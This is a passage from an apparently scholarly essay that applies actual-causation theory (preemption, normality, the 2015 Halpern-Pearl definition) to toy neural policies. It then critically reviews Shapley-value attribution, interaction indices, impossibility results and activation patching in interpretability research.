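At (1,1), the hidden term is 0 in all three networks. If we set X to 0 in the X-first network and let the hidden unit respond, it rises to ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 and the output stays at 1. If we instead freeze the hidden unit at its actual value of 0, the output falls to 0, so X is a cause under the 2015 definition. Setting Y to 0 leaves the output at 1 whether or not we freeze the unit, so Y is neither a cause nor part of one.

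The table gives the results for each network with its hidden term frozen at 0, and for a model without a hidden term.

| Causal model | Output if X becomes 0 | Output if Y becomes 0 | Cause of output 1 at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues and output only | 1 | 1 | the pair |
| X-first network | 0 | 1 | X |
| Y-first network | 1 | 0 | Y |
| Averaging network | ½ | ½ | each cue |

The table assumes that each cue can only be 0 or 1. If a cue could also be 2, raising either cue to 2 would change the output from 1 to 2, so each cue would count as a cause in every row. We can avoid this by defining the effect as "the output is at least 1".

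The X-first network is wired like the diagram of early preemption. X drives the output directly and inhibits the unit through which Y would have driven it. In the averaging network, each cue supplies half of the output at (1,1). Neither half is enough by itself, so the two cues work jointly there, as they do under AND. When only one cue is present, the hidden term acts as a backup and supplies the missing half, so the network as a whole behaves like OR.

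Which cues count as causes in the averaging network also depends on how the output becomes an action. If the policy acts whenever the output reaches a threshold, any threshold above 0 and no higher than 1 gives the same behaviour when both cues are 0 or both are 1. But changing one cue from 1 to 0 lowers the output to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.75, that is too low for the policy to act, so each cue is a cause of the action. With a threshold of 0.25, the policy still acts, so the cause is the pair again. The other two networks don't have this problem, because their outputs fall all the way to 0.

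The verdicts still hold when the cues are unequal, as real cues usually are. Let X be 0.9, Y be 1 and the threshold 0.75. The hidden unit of the X-first network is then at 0.1. If we freeze it there and set X to 0, the output is 0.1 and the policy doesn't act. If we set Y to 0 instead, the output is at least 0.9 and the policy acts. X is still the only cause of the action, even though Y is the stronger cue and the intact network's output equals Y.

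### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

A model of the bottle with only the two throws and the shattering is the OR policy at (1,1), so Suzy's and Billy's throws play the same role in it. To handle this kind of late preemption, Halpern and Pearl had already added variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Halpern explains that the 2015 definition then lets us hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of 0. With that value fixed, the bottle stays intact if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because the bottle shatters whether or not he throws.

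When we add internal units to a simple model, we can hold them fixed, but we don't have to. A cue that is a cause by itself in the simple model therefore remains one, as long as the new units don't change how the output responds. The status of a cue that was only part of a cause can change. In the table, adding a hidden unit makes X a cause by itself and Y no longer part of any cause, or the reverse, depending on the network.

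It might seem that the most detailed model should settle the matter. But we can describe the same activity with different variables. Suppose a middle layer of the X-first network carries X, Y and the hidden unit H = ReLU(Y − X), and the output is X + H. Now define

K = X + H − Y.

Because X + H is the maximum, K always equals ReLU(X − Y). The output therefore also equals Y + K, the formula for the Y-first network. A researcher who described this layer with X, Y and K would freeze K at 0 and conclude that Y was the cause. This kind of redescription is common because the features researchers extract from a network often combine the activity of many units.

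We have reasons to prefer H in this small network. To show that Y is a cause, we have to hold K at 0 with Y at 0 and X at 1. By the definition of K, this requires H to be −1, which a ReLU unit can't produce. To show that X is a cause, we need H to be 0, which the unit can produce, though not with those inputs. The output is also connected to X and H but not to Y. In a larger network, later parts may take sums of many units as input, so the wiring may not favour either description as clearly.

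Some philosophers want a definition of causation that gives the same results across causal models. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* starts from a relation of "production", which fits the clearest cases of causation but varies from one model to another. It then weakens that relation to get a definition of causation that doesn't vary. Its models must also specify which values of each variable are defaults, information that the equations alone don't contain.

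### Identical equations, different intuitions

Defaults entered the debate because agreeing on the variables may not be enough to identify causes. In *Structural Equations and Causation*, Hall (2007) argues that standard accounts fail because they don't distinguish a system's default states from departures from them. The problem appears when people judge causes differently in two situations that have the same equations and actual values.

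Hall's example of a railway switch shows how this can happen. An engineer flips the switch, so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train would have arrived either way. Let F stand for the flip, and R and L for the train taking the right-hand and left-hand track:

R = F, L = 1 − F, arrival = max(R, L).

The train case has the same equations and actual values as a case of early preemption in which Billy throws a rock only if Suzy doesn't. F becomes Suzy's throw, R her rock hitting the bottle, and L Billy's throw, and shattering replaces arrival. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the shattering, but few would say that the flip caused the arrival. The 2015 definition must count both as causes, because in each case the effect disappears if we hold L at 0 and remove F. Halpern notes that the flip stops being a cause if one variable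 records which track the train takes, because we then have no separate L to hold at 0.

With Y fixed at 1, the X-first network has these equations too, with X's direct contribution as R and the hidden unit as L. X might produce the output, like Suzy's throw, or only select the route by which something else produces it, like the switch. We can find out by setting Y to 0. X still produces an output of 1 by itself, just as Suzy's throw would break the bottle if Billy weren't there, whereas flipping the switch can't make a train arrive if there is no train. The equations matched only because neither Y nor the train's presence was a variable in them. This supports those who blame an unsuitable model in such cases rather than the definition of causation.

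Other pairs are harder to separate. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. The person survives if there is an antidote or no poison, so this is the OR policy at (1,1). Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival, though if two rocks hit a window at the same time, many would say that each one broke it. A driving policy could have the same structure as the antidote case if the car continues unless there is a pedestrian ahead and no barrier in between. When there is a barrier and no pedestrian, it seems odd to say that the car continued because of the barrier.

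In reply, Halpern and Hitchcock use normality to separate the two cases. They permit comparisons only with situations at least as normal as the actual one. To show that the antidote mattered, we have to imagine poison in the coffee and no antidote, which this rule excludes. To show that one rock mattered, we imagine that nobody threw the other, which the rule allows because there is nothing abnormal about it.

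Schumacher found a problem with this reply. Suppose both railway tracks are blocked, and the engineer flips the switch to the right. The older Halpern-Pearl definitions count the flip as a cause of the train's failure to arrive, because the flip would have mattered if the left-hand track had been clear. Clear tracks are more normal than blocked ones, so appealing to normality doesn't rule out this comparison. Halpern points out that the 2015 definition avoids the problem without appealing to normality, because it doesn't let us treat a track that was actually blocked as clear.

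Normality also seems to make causation depend partly on our expectations. *Structural Equations and Beyond* (2013) argues that this is a difficulty for recent accounts because actual causation appears objective, and proposes combining their two kinds of possibility in a single theory of counterfactuals. In *Structural Equations and Causation*, Hitchcock (2009) answers Hall's criticism and gives counterexamples to Hall's alternative theory, which also uses defaults.

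The ambiguity in "normal" is easy to see in a trained network. To show that X is a cause in the X-first network, we hold the hidden unit at 0 while X is 0 and Y is 1. This state never occurs in the intact network, because the unit always switches on then. If "normal" means "can occur in the intact network", the test is not allowed, and the pair becomes the cause in all three networks. If it means that units are at rest, the test is allowed, and the verdicts for the three networks differ again.

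Halpern reasons in the first way about the railway. He considers it abnormal for the train not to take the left-hand track when the switch is set to the left, and so excludes the flip as a cause. But Billy doing nothing when Suzy doesn't throw would be just as contrary to the story. To keep Suzy's throw as a cause, we have to give more weight to the fact that not throwing rocks is a default. We can't learn from either case how to weigh a unit's resting state against its usual response to its inputs.

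### Is self-repair a form of preemption?

Self-repair in language models looks like early preemption, because backup heads contribute more to a task once researchers remove the heads that normally perform it. But anti-erasure and normalisation can also restore the output, so we would need several observations from inside the network to justify this reading.

Removing the main pathway should destroy the answer if we hold the backups at their activity in the intact network. This test applies the 2015 definition to a network's components, and it is close to McGrath and colleagues' comparison of direct and total effects. In the X-first network, X has a direct effect of 1 at (1,1), because removing X lowers the output by 1 when we freeze the hidden unit. Its total effect is 0, because the hidden unit makes up the whole loss when we let it respond. Preemption should therefore produce a large direct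 effect and a small total effect, but other mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

The backup should also be inactive before the removal. Bernstein imagines a rock lying on the ground, programmed to fly at a window if another rock fails. The backup rock could take over at any moment, but no chain of events runs from it to the broken window. Some of the backup heads in GPT-2 small don't fit this description, because they already behaved much like name movers before the knockout. If they were already contributing to the answer, they were closer to joint or overdetermining causes than to preempted ones.

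The backup's inactivity also has to result from the main pathway's success. In the X-first network, we could cut only the connection by which X inhibits the hidden unit. At (1,1), the hidden unit would then rise from 0 to 1 and the output from 1 to 2. A similar overshoot in a language model would be good evidence for preemption, because the backup would have switched on while the main pathway was still working. In Pythia-410M, researchers would have to cut indirect connections too, since cutting the direct ones did not activate the backups. Attention heads in the same layer read the same input and can't affect each other within a pass at one position, so a main head can inhibit a backup at that position only if the backup is in a later layer.

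Anti-erasure is harder to rule out because it can have the same equations as a backup. Suppose a component contributes C = 1 and a backup contributes B = 1 − C, so the output is C + B. In a second network, the component still contributes C, but another part always adds 1 and a later part subtracts S, which equals C, so the output is 1 + C − S. Substituting B for 1 − S gives the same equation. In both networks, removing the component has no total effect, and removing it while holding B or S fixed lowers the output by 1.

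In an example from Hitchcock (2007), a bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives, but it seems wrong to credit the bodyguard, who cancelled a danger he had also created. In the same way, a component that triggers its own suppression doesn't seem to produce the answer, so we would want to distinguish it from a working pathway that has a backup. To do so, researchers would have to record whether the later component starts adding to the answer when the first is removed or only stops subtracting from it. They would also have to find whatever was supplying the answer all along.

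Even if one head clearly preempted another, this would not show that the policy tracks X rather than Y, because both heads might carry the same cue, as the name movers and their backups do. To show that one cue preempts another, researchers would have to remove the main pathway while X and Y indicated different actions. If the backup then produced the action that Y indicated, and had been inactive before because X's pathway was working, it would be reasonable to say that the intact policy had acted on X and would have used Y only if X's pathway failed.

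## Do Shapley values give each cue its share?

Researchers have to look inside the network to tell a working pathway from a backup, but attribution methods need only its inputs and outputs. These methods divide a model's output among its inputs, so for a policy that uses two cues, we could report how much each one contributed instead of choosing between them. The most popular ones use a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

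### Dividing the output between two cues

Shapley wanted to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. A value function v gives the amount that each group of players could win without the others. Suppose the players join one at a time, in a random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount that the player adds on joining. In a later paper, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as what a player can expect to add to a coalition that forms at random. With n players, player i's value is

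φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

This is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The values add up to what all the players win together.
- Two players who always add the same amount get the same value.
- A player who never adds anything gets zero.
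- If we add two games together, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two games.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to machine learning under the name SHAP. The inputs are the players, and the model's output is the winnings. They showed that six existing attribution methods assign one number to each input and add the numbers up. They proved that Shapley values are the only numbers of this kind that satisfy three conditions. The numbers must add up to the output, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every combination.

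To use the formula on a policy, we have to decide what the policy outputs when a cue is missing. The simplest choice is to give missing cues a baseline value. With two cues there are only two possible orders, so

φ_X = ½[v(X) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(Y)].

For the state (1,1) and the baseline (0,0), X and Y each get a share of ½ whether the policy outputs the OR, the AND or the average of the two cues. Under OR, X raises the output from 0 to 1 if it joins first and adds nothing if it joins second, which averages to ½. Under AND, X adds nothing if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, which has the same average. If the policy outputs the average of the cues, X adds ½ in either order. The same calculations apply to Y.

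Any method that meets the first two conditions gives these same shares, because the output rises by 1 and the cues are interchangeable. The degree of responsibility could differ between OR and AND only because it doesn't have to add up to a fixed total.

Equal shares therefore don't reveal redundancy. When each cue has a share of ½, removing one halves the output of the averaging policy, but leaves it at 1 under OR and reduces it to 0 under AND. The shares are also identical for the three networks that compute the same maximum, since Shapley values for inputs depend only on how the output responds to those inputs.

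### Measuring the interaction

We can recover the missing information with an interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens put on an axiomatic footing in the 1990s. For two cues it is

I = v(both) − v(X) − v(Y) + v(neither).

The interaction index compares the effect of adding both cues with the sum of their separate effects. At (1,1), with the baseline (0,0), the index is −1 for OR, +1 for AND and 0 for the average. Under OR, each cue alone raises the output by 1, but both together also raise it by 1.

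A negative index does not indicate redundancy when the output falls. For example, if we explain the state (0,0) against the baseline (1,1), the OR policy's output drops by 1 and the index is still −1. The index has the same sign as the change in output, so the cues do more together than separately. This matches the four-policy table, where the OR policy's action depends on each cue at (0,0) and on neither at (1,1).

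With two cues, the baseline output, the two shares and the interaction index together determine the whole policy. For example, v(X) = v(neither) + φ_X − I/2, which for OR gives 0 + ½ + ½ = 1. With more cues, the baseline, shares and pairwise indices are not enough to determine the policy. Each pairwise index averages the pair's interaction over the possible combinations of other cues. Under the majority policy, X and Y have an interaction of +1 when Z is absent, because both are needed for a majority. When Z is present, their interaction is −1, because either one is then enough, so their index averages to 0.

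The majority policy and a policy that averages three cues each give every cue a share of ⅓ and every pair an interaction of 0. We need the three-way interaction to tell them apart. It adds the output for all three cues to the outputs for single cues, then subtracts the outputs for pairs and for no cues. This gives 1 + 0 − 3 − 0 = −2 for the majority policy and 0 for the average.

The shares also depend on the baseline. The signpost policy follows sign X and uses sign Y only when X is blank. Its output is −1 for left and 1 for right. If both signs read "right" and the baseline is two blank signs, each sign gets ½ and the interaction is −1. If the baseline is instead two signs reading "left", the output rises from −1 to 1, and X gets the whole 2 while Y gets nothing. Choosing between these baselines is the same as choosing between blanking and contrary substitution.

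Each cue's share also depends on which output we divide. In the two-weight model, the cues contribute 0.8 and 0.2 to the score, and these are also their Shapley values against a baseline of zero. If we instead divide the action, counting going right as 1 and standing still as 0, each cue gets ½ because either cue alone is enough to make the model go right. The weaker cue's share rises from 0.2 to 0.5 even though the model is the same.

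### Filling in a missing cue

We can average the output over values that a missing cue took in training, rather than choose one baseline. The two common ways to do this differ most when cues agree.

Filling in by intervention means fixing the present cues and drawing the missing ones from their usual distribution, whatever values the present cues have. Filling in by conditioning means drawing the missing cues only from cases in which the present cues had their actual values. If X and Y always agreed and X is 1, intervention sometimes sets Y to 0, whereas conditioning always sets it to 1.

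Suppose that (0,0) and (1,1) each made up half of training, and consider the policy that uses only X. At (1,1):

| Cues present | Output by intervention | Output by conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| neither | ½ | ½ |
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | ½ | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Interventional Shapley values give X ½ and Y 0. Conditional Shapley values give each cue ¼. Y gets a share even though the policy never reads it, because when Y is 1 we can infer that X is 1, and therefore that the output is 1. Both versions divide a total of ½, which is the output of 1 minus its training average of ½.

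The next table gives the shares and the interaction index at (1,1) for each policy.

| Policy | X, Y by intervention | Interaction | X, Y by conditioning | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | ½, 0 | 0 | ¼, ¼ | −½ |
| Y | 0, ½ | 0 | ¼, ¼ | −½ |
| X AND Y | ¼, ¼ | +½ | ¼, ¼ | −½ |
| X OR Y | ¼, ¼ | −½ | ¼, ¼ | −½ |
| average | ¼, ¼ | 0 | ¼, ¼ | −½ |

Each policy has a different row when Shapley values are computed by intervention, but all the policies have the same row when the values are computed by conditioning. The conditional interaction index also indicates redundancy even for a policy that ignores one of the cues.

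The values in the intervention columns depend on how missing cues are sampled. When both cues were missing, we drew them together, so they still agreed. Quantitative Input Influence, an earlier method, draws each missing input separately. When both cues are missing, the OR policy then outputs 1 three-quarters of the time and the AND policy one quarter of the time, so each cue's share is ⅛ under OR and ⅜ under AND. The shares differ only because the totals being divided are different.

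### Why conditioning cannot separate the policies

The identical rows follow from a general fact with a short proof. Let f and g be two policies that agree on every input with positive probability in training. Choose any set of cues S and any training input.

1. Conditioning on the values of S leaves only inputs that occur in training.
2. f and g give the same output on all of those inputs, so their average outputs are equal.
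3. This holds for every S, so f and g have the same value function.
4. Shapley values and interaction indices depend only on the value function, so these are the same too.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) uses the core of this argument in comparing two versions of a model that differ only on inputs outside the data. In the four-policy table, all the policies that fit the training agree on every training input, so no calculation based on conditional values can show which of them a network has learned.

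A few conflicting examples make the policies distinguishable in principle, but the difference is so small that sampling error could easily hide it. Suppose the cues disagree in 2% of states, split evenly between the two kinds of conflict. At (1,1), conditioning then gives shares of 0.26 for X and 0.24 for the other cue under the X policy, and 0.245 for each cue under the OR policy.

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, has the same limitation. It divides the information that two cues carry about an outcome into four parts. The redundant part is available from either cue, two unique parts are each available from only one cue, and the synergistic part is available only from both together. In our training data, X alone carries one bit of information about the action, as does Y alone, and the two together also carry one bit. Therefore

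redundant + unique to X = 1,

redundant + unique to Y = 1,

redundant + unique to X + unique to Y + synergistic = 1.

If no part can be negative, the redundant part must be 1 bit and the others 0. This holds for every policy in the four-policy table, including the one that never reads Y, because the decomposition measures redundancy in the data and all the policies produce the same data in training. Feeding the policies independent cues would show that the X policy ignores Y. OR and AND would still give identical results, because they differ only in which value we label 0 and which 1, and measures of information don't depend on the labels.

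### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditioning. Because these values are hard to compute, they proposed approximations that treat the inputs as independent, which amounts to filling in missing inputs by intervention. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong. Its first example is the X policy with two equally likely training states, where conditioning gives a Shapley value of a quarter to an input the function doesn't use.

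Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of the world from the number fed into the model. Whatever makes two features agree in the world, we can still feed the model X = 1 and Y = 0. Since the inputs cause the output, we don't need to know how the features affect one another. But for a policy that takes in an image, X and Y are patterns in the pixels, so we have to produce an image in which they conflict.

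Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loan data and let hypothetical applicants change up to ten of their features to the average value, starting with those with the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking used interventional values rather than conditional ones. Conditional values gave credit to features that the model didn't use, and changing those had no effect on the prediction.

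Their second case gave the opposite result. They took gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to pick one input from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because conditional values also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had ignored. Interventional values did about as well when the model spread its weights across correlated inputs. The researchers wanted to know which genes matter in the patients, and used the model only to find out.

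When we ask which cue a trained policy tracks, we want to explain the policy, so Chen and colleagues' argument favours intervention. The same reasoning answers the objection in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that Shapley values and many other methods credit suppressor variables, which are inputs with no statistical association with the target. Suppose a camera records a signal plus glare, and a second sensor records only the glare. A good policy subtracts the second reading from the first. The second sensor alone carries no information about the target, but the policy uses it, so it should get some credit.

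*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes to unify the two versions. In our example, Y's conditional share of ¼ under the X policy would consist of 0 from the policy and ¼ from Y's agreement with X. Reporting both numbers would keep a researcher from mistaking the full ¼ for the policy's use of Y.

### The case against intervention

The main objection to intervention is that it tests a model on inputs unlike its training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditioning for risk management and think intervention can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with inputs X₁, X₂ and their product, X₃. If we fix the first two and draw the third independently, we almost always create an impossible input.

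They also cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones that SHAP uses, so the explanations made the models look fair. Similarly, when cues conflict, a policy's response could reflect the strangeness of the picture rather than the policy's normal use of either cue.

If two cues always agreed in training, however, we can't avoid unfamiliar inputs, because a policy that tracks one cue differs from a policy that tracks the other only in states that never occurred in training. The best we can do is make the conflicts otherwise realistic, for example by moving the coin in CoinRun instead of pasting half of one picture onto another.

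Kumar and colleagues use a copied input to show a further problem with conditioning, which is that the shares depend on how many of the agreeing cues the researcher lists. Suppose that a car moves only if the road is clear and the traffic light is green, and that these conditions are independent and each holds half the time. When both hold, conditioning gives each a share of 3/8. Adding a second light that always matches the first raises the clear road's share to 5/12 and gives each light 1/6, so the two lights together get 1/3, less than the single light had before. The shares change in this way whether or not the policy reads the second light.

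### Adding knowledge of causes

Two variants of the Shapley value use information about why the cues agree. One is the causal Shapley value, proposed by Heskes and colleagues in 2020, which includes the effect that changing one feature would have on the others. Calculating it requires a causal graph of the features. If a level generator sets both cues, changing Y doesn't change X, so Y gets 0 under the X policy. If Y causes X, setting Y to 1 also sets X to 1, and Y gets ¼. That ¼ is reasonable as a measure of the effect of changing Y in the world, but it would be misleading as evidence of which cue the policy reads.

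Asymmetric Shapley values, from Frye and colleagues, drop the symmetry condition and average over only some of the orders in which cues could join. They fill in missing cues by conditioning. Kumar and colleagues explain that a researcher who knows that X causes Y can require X to join first. In our example, X then gets the full ½ and Y gets 0. By the proof above, this is true even for the policy that reads only Y.

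### Can the shares predict the effect of a change?

Even with intervention, a Shapley value may not show how the output would change if an input changed. Kumar and colleagues give a one-input example, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so x gets a share of 2. The output is at its maximum there, so moving x in either direction lowers it, even though a large positive share might suggest that raising x would raise the output further.

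Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their result covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP with intervention has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline.

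The theorem concerns small changes to an input around its actual value, and makes two main assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously in this range, and the baseline distribution includes some values outside it.
- The possible models are flexible enough to behave in any simple piecewise-linear way outside the range, as moderately large neural networks are.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour within the range and any share, some model has both. In the simplest case, with one input and one baseline point, completeness makes the share equal to the output at x minus the output at the baseline. The output can still be rising, falling or flat near x, because changes in the output elsewhere can produce the required difference.

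So no test based only on an input's share can reliably tell two local behaviours apart. Bilodeau and colleagues measure such a test by its sensitivity and specificity, the rates at which it correctly identifies each behaviour. If the test has to work for every model in the class, the two rates can't add up to more than 1, which random guessing also achieves.

That is a worst-case result, and trained networks might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if increasing an individual input would raise the output more than decreasing it, and if the output responded unusually strongly to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on local sensitivity sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they did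 no better than guessing on images.

The theorem doesn't cover cues with only two values, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for inputs with more than a few values. Contrary substitution can also move a cue all the way to its baseline value, but the theorem covers only smaller changes. Still, OR and AND show the same failure on a small scale. Each cue gets the same share under both functions at (1,1), but removing one cue changes the output only under AND.

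Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then testing the model directly. This can take many evaluations. For ten inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 would detect a small but definite response more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided that the output can't change too steeply. But with two binary cues, four evaluations reveal the whole policy. An exact Shapley calculation with a baseline uses the same four outputs, so we lose information if we report only the shares.

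### When equally good models disagree

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies when inputs are highly correlated. No ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once if equally good models rely on the inputs in different orders. A faithful ranking matches the model it describes, a stable one stays the same across equally good models, and a complete one puts every pair of inputs in order.

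The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. Suppose one training run produces the X policy and another produces the Y policy. A faithful and complete ranking must put X first for the X policy and Y first for the Y policy, so it isn't stable. The maze agents are a real example, since they came to prefer either red or green lines after identical training. The result rules out a single correct ranking for the training procedure, but each agent can still have its own correct ranking.

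We could give up completeness and treat the two cues as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attribution to groups can succeed. At (1,1), with the baseline (0,0), the group containing X and Y correctly gets a credit of 1 under all four policies, but this credit no longer shows which cue the policy tracks.

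### An input that settles the output but scores zero

Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and their collaborators object that Shapley values can mislead even when the inputs are independent. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two binary inputs. The output is 1 whenever the first input is 1. When the first input is 0, the output is −½ if the second is 0 and 3/2 if the second is 1.

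At (1,1) the output is 1, and the first input is enough to guarantee this. With all four states equally likely, the average outputs are:

| Inputs present | Average output |
|---|---|
| neither | ¾ |
| first | 1 |
| second | 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

The first input adds ¼ if it joins first and subtracts ¼ if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second adds ½ if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its value is ¼. The second input therefore gets all the credit, even though the first determines the output and the second makes no difference at (1,1).

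Létoffé and colleagues call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output. This is close to the NESS test, which also looks for a necessary part of a sufficient set. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, an irrelevant input can score higher than a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations, and suggests that the calculation includes sets of inputs it should leave out.

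A defender could reply that relevance is about what guarantees the output, whereas a Shapley value is about why the output differs from its average. Janzing and colleagues answer another criticism in a similar way, arguing that an input exactly at its average shouldn't get credit for moving a sum away from its average. The zero in the example also comes from two effects that cancel, ¼ and −¼, so anyone who looked at them separately would see that the first input matters. But if we accept this defence, we can no longer read a zero score in the usual way, as meaning that the input is unimportant.

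The critics have since moved closer to Shapley's rule. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the choice of value function. Létoffé and colleagues keep the formula but replace the average output with a value of 1 if a set of inputs guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. The first input in the example then gets 1 and the second gets 0. At (1,1), X scores 1 and Y scores 0 under our X policy, so the correction stops credit from going to an unused cue. It doesn't reveal redundancy, because each cue again scores ½ under both OR and AND.

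For complex models, checking every possible input takes too long, so Létoffé and colleagues check whether a set guarantees the output within a sample, which can be the training data. If X and Y always agreed there, Y = 1 guarantees output 1 within the sample even when the policy reads only X, and each cue gets ½ under every policy in the four-policy table. Avoiding this requires a sample that includes states in which the cues conflict.

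## What can be learned by intervening on several pathways at once?

Shapley values for cues can't show whether a network carries a cue along one pathway or several. To find out, researchers have to change activity inside the network. Changing one pathway at a time can miss redundancy, just as changing one cue at a time can.

### Removing and restoring a pathway

The simplest method is ablation. An experimenter runs the network twice on the same input, the second time replacing one component's activity with zero or with its average over many inputs. The network recomputes everything after that component, and any change in the output is the effect of the removal.

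Activation patching takes the replacement from another run of the same network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the second prompt and save its internal activity.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, but overwrite one component's activity with the saved version.
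4. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat this for the other components.

Zeroing a component removes everything it carries, which might include the landmark and the language of the text. Patching from the Louvre prompt changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt changes only the language. Patching therefore applies contrary substitution to a pathway, while zeroing and averaging are closer to blanking.

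Patching can copy activity from an altered prompt into an intact run to find what breaks the answer, or from the intact run into the altered one to find what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests can give very different results.

Suppose pathways A and B each carry 1 in the intact run and 0 in the damaged run. The table shows how much the output falls when we remove pathways from the intact run, and how much it rises when we restore one in the damaged run.

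| How the pathways combine | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Restore A | Restore B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum, half from each | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain: A feeds B, B feeds the output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the pathways run side by side, restoring A in the damaged run leaves the network in the same state as removing only B from the intact run. The gain from restoring A therefore equals the loss from removing both pathways minus the loss from removing B. For OR, this is 1 − 0 = 1. Restoration finds OR pathways because the damaged run has already removed every pathway that carries the difference between the prompts, including any that the experimenter doesn't know about. (The loss from removing both, minus the two separate losses, is the interaction index from the previous section with its sign reversed.)

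When there are exactly two parallel pathways, the earlier proof about conflicting cues also applies, with the intact and damaged runs in place of the two training states. Changing a single pathway must then affect the output in at least one of the runs.

The last row of the table illustrates why restoring components one at a time can't show whether they are alternatives or successive stages of one pathway, even if each one brings back the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron brings back the answer, because its saved activity already reflects both words. Removing one component from the intact run distinguishes the two cases, because the model loses the answer only if the components are stages of one pathway.

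The result also depends on what we measure. Suppose a policy adds the contributions of two pathways, each worth ½, and acts whenever the total is at least 0.4. Removing the first pathway, the second, or both lowers the output by ½, ½ and 1 respectively. But the policy stops acting only when both are removed, so the losses in the action are 0, 0 and 1, which is the pattern for OR. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploring a network, since a component can matter without pushing the output across a threshold by itself.

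### What single removals miss

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that redundancy predictably biases interpretability research. Most methods change one component at a time and keep those that affect the output, so they tend to discard redundant ones. The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

The redundancy need not be exact. Mueller describes two neurons that both push a third towards the top of its range. For example, the third neuron's activity might be the logistic function of 6A + 6B − 3, where A and B are each 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Its activity is almost 1 when both neurons are active, 0.95 when one is and 0.05 when neither is. Removing either neuron lowers it by about 0.05, while removing both lowers it by 0.95. A search that removed one neuron at a time and ignored effects below 0.1 would discard both.

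In cases of preemption, Mueller expects a search to find the main component but miss the backup until someone removes the main one. The search finds the main component only if the backup is imperfect, unlike the hidden unit in the X-first network. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that known backups are imperfect, so removing the main component usually still has a noticeable effect.

Mueller recommends testing components in both directions, by removing activity where it is present and injecting it where it is absent. We can also measure effects on components inside the model instead of on the final output. An earlier study of Pythia-70M, a small language model, had traced its ability to continue numbered lists to a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but the resulting circuit didn't explain where that feature came from. Mueller searched for causes of the feature itself and found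 a chain from detectors of particular numbers to detectors of increasing sequences. For a policy with two cues, we could similarly measure each cue's effect on its own pathway. This would show that both pathways run, though in a case of trumping the output might still depend on only one.

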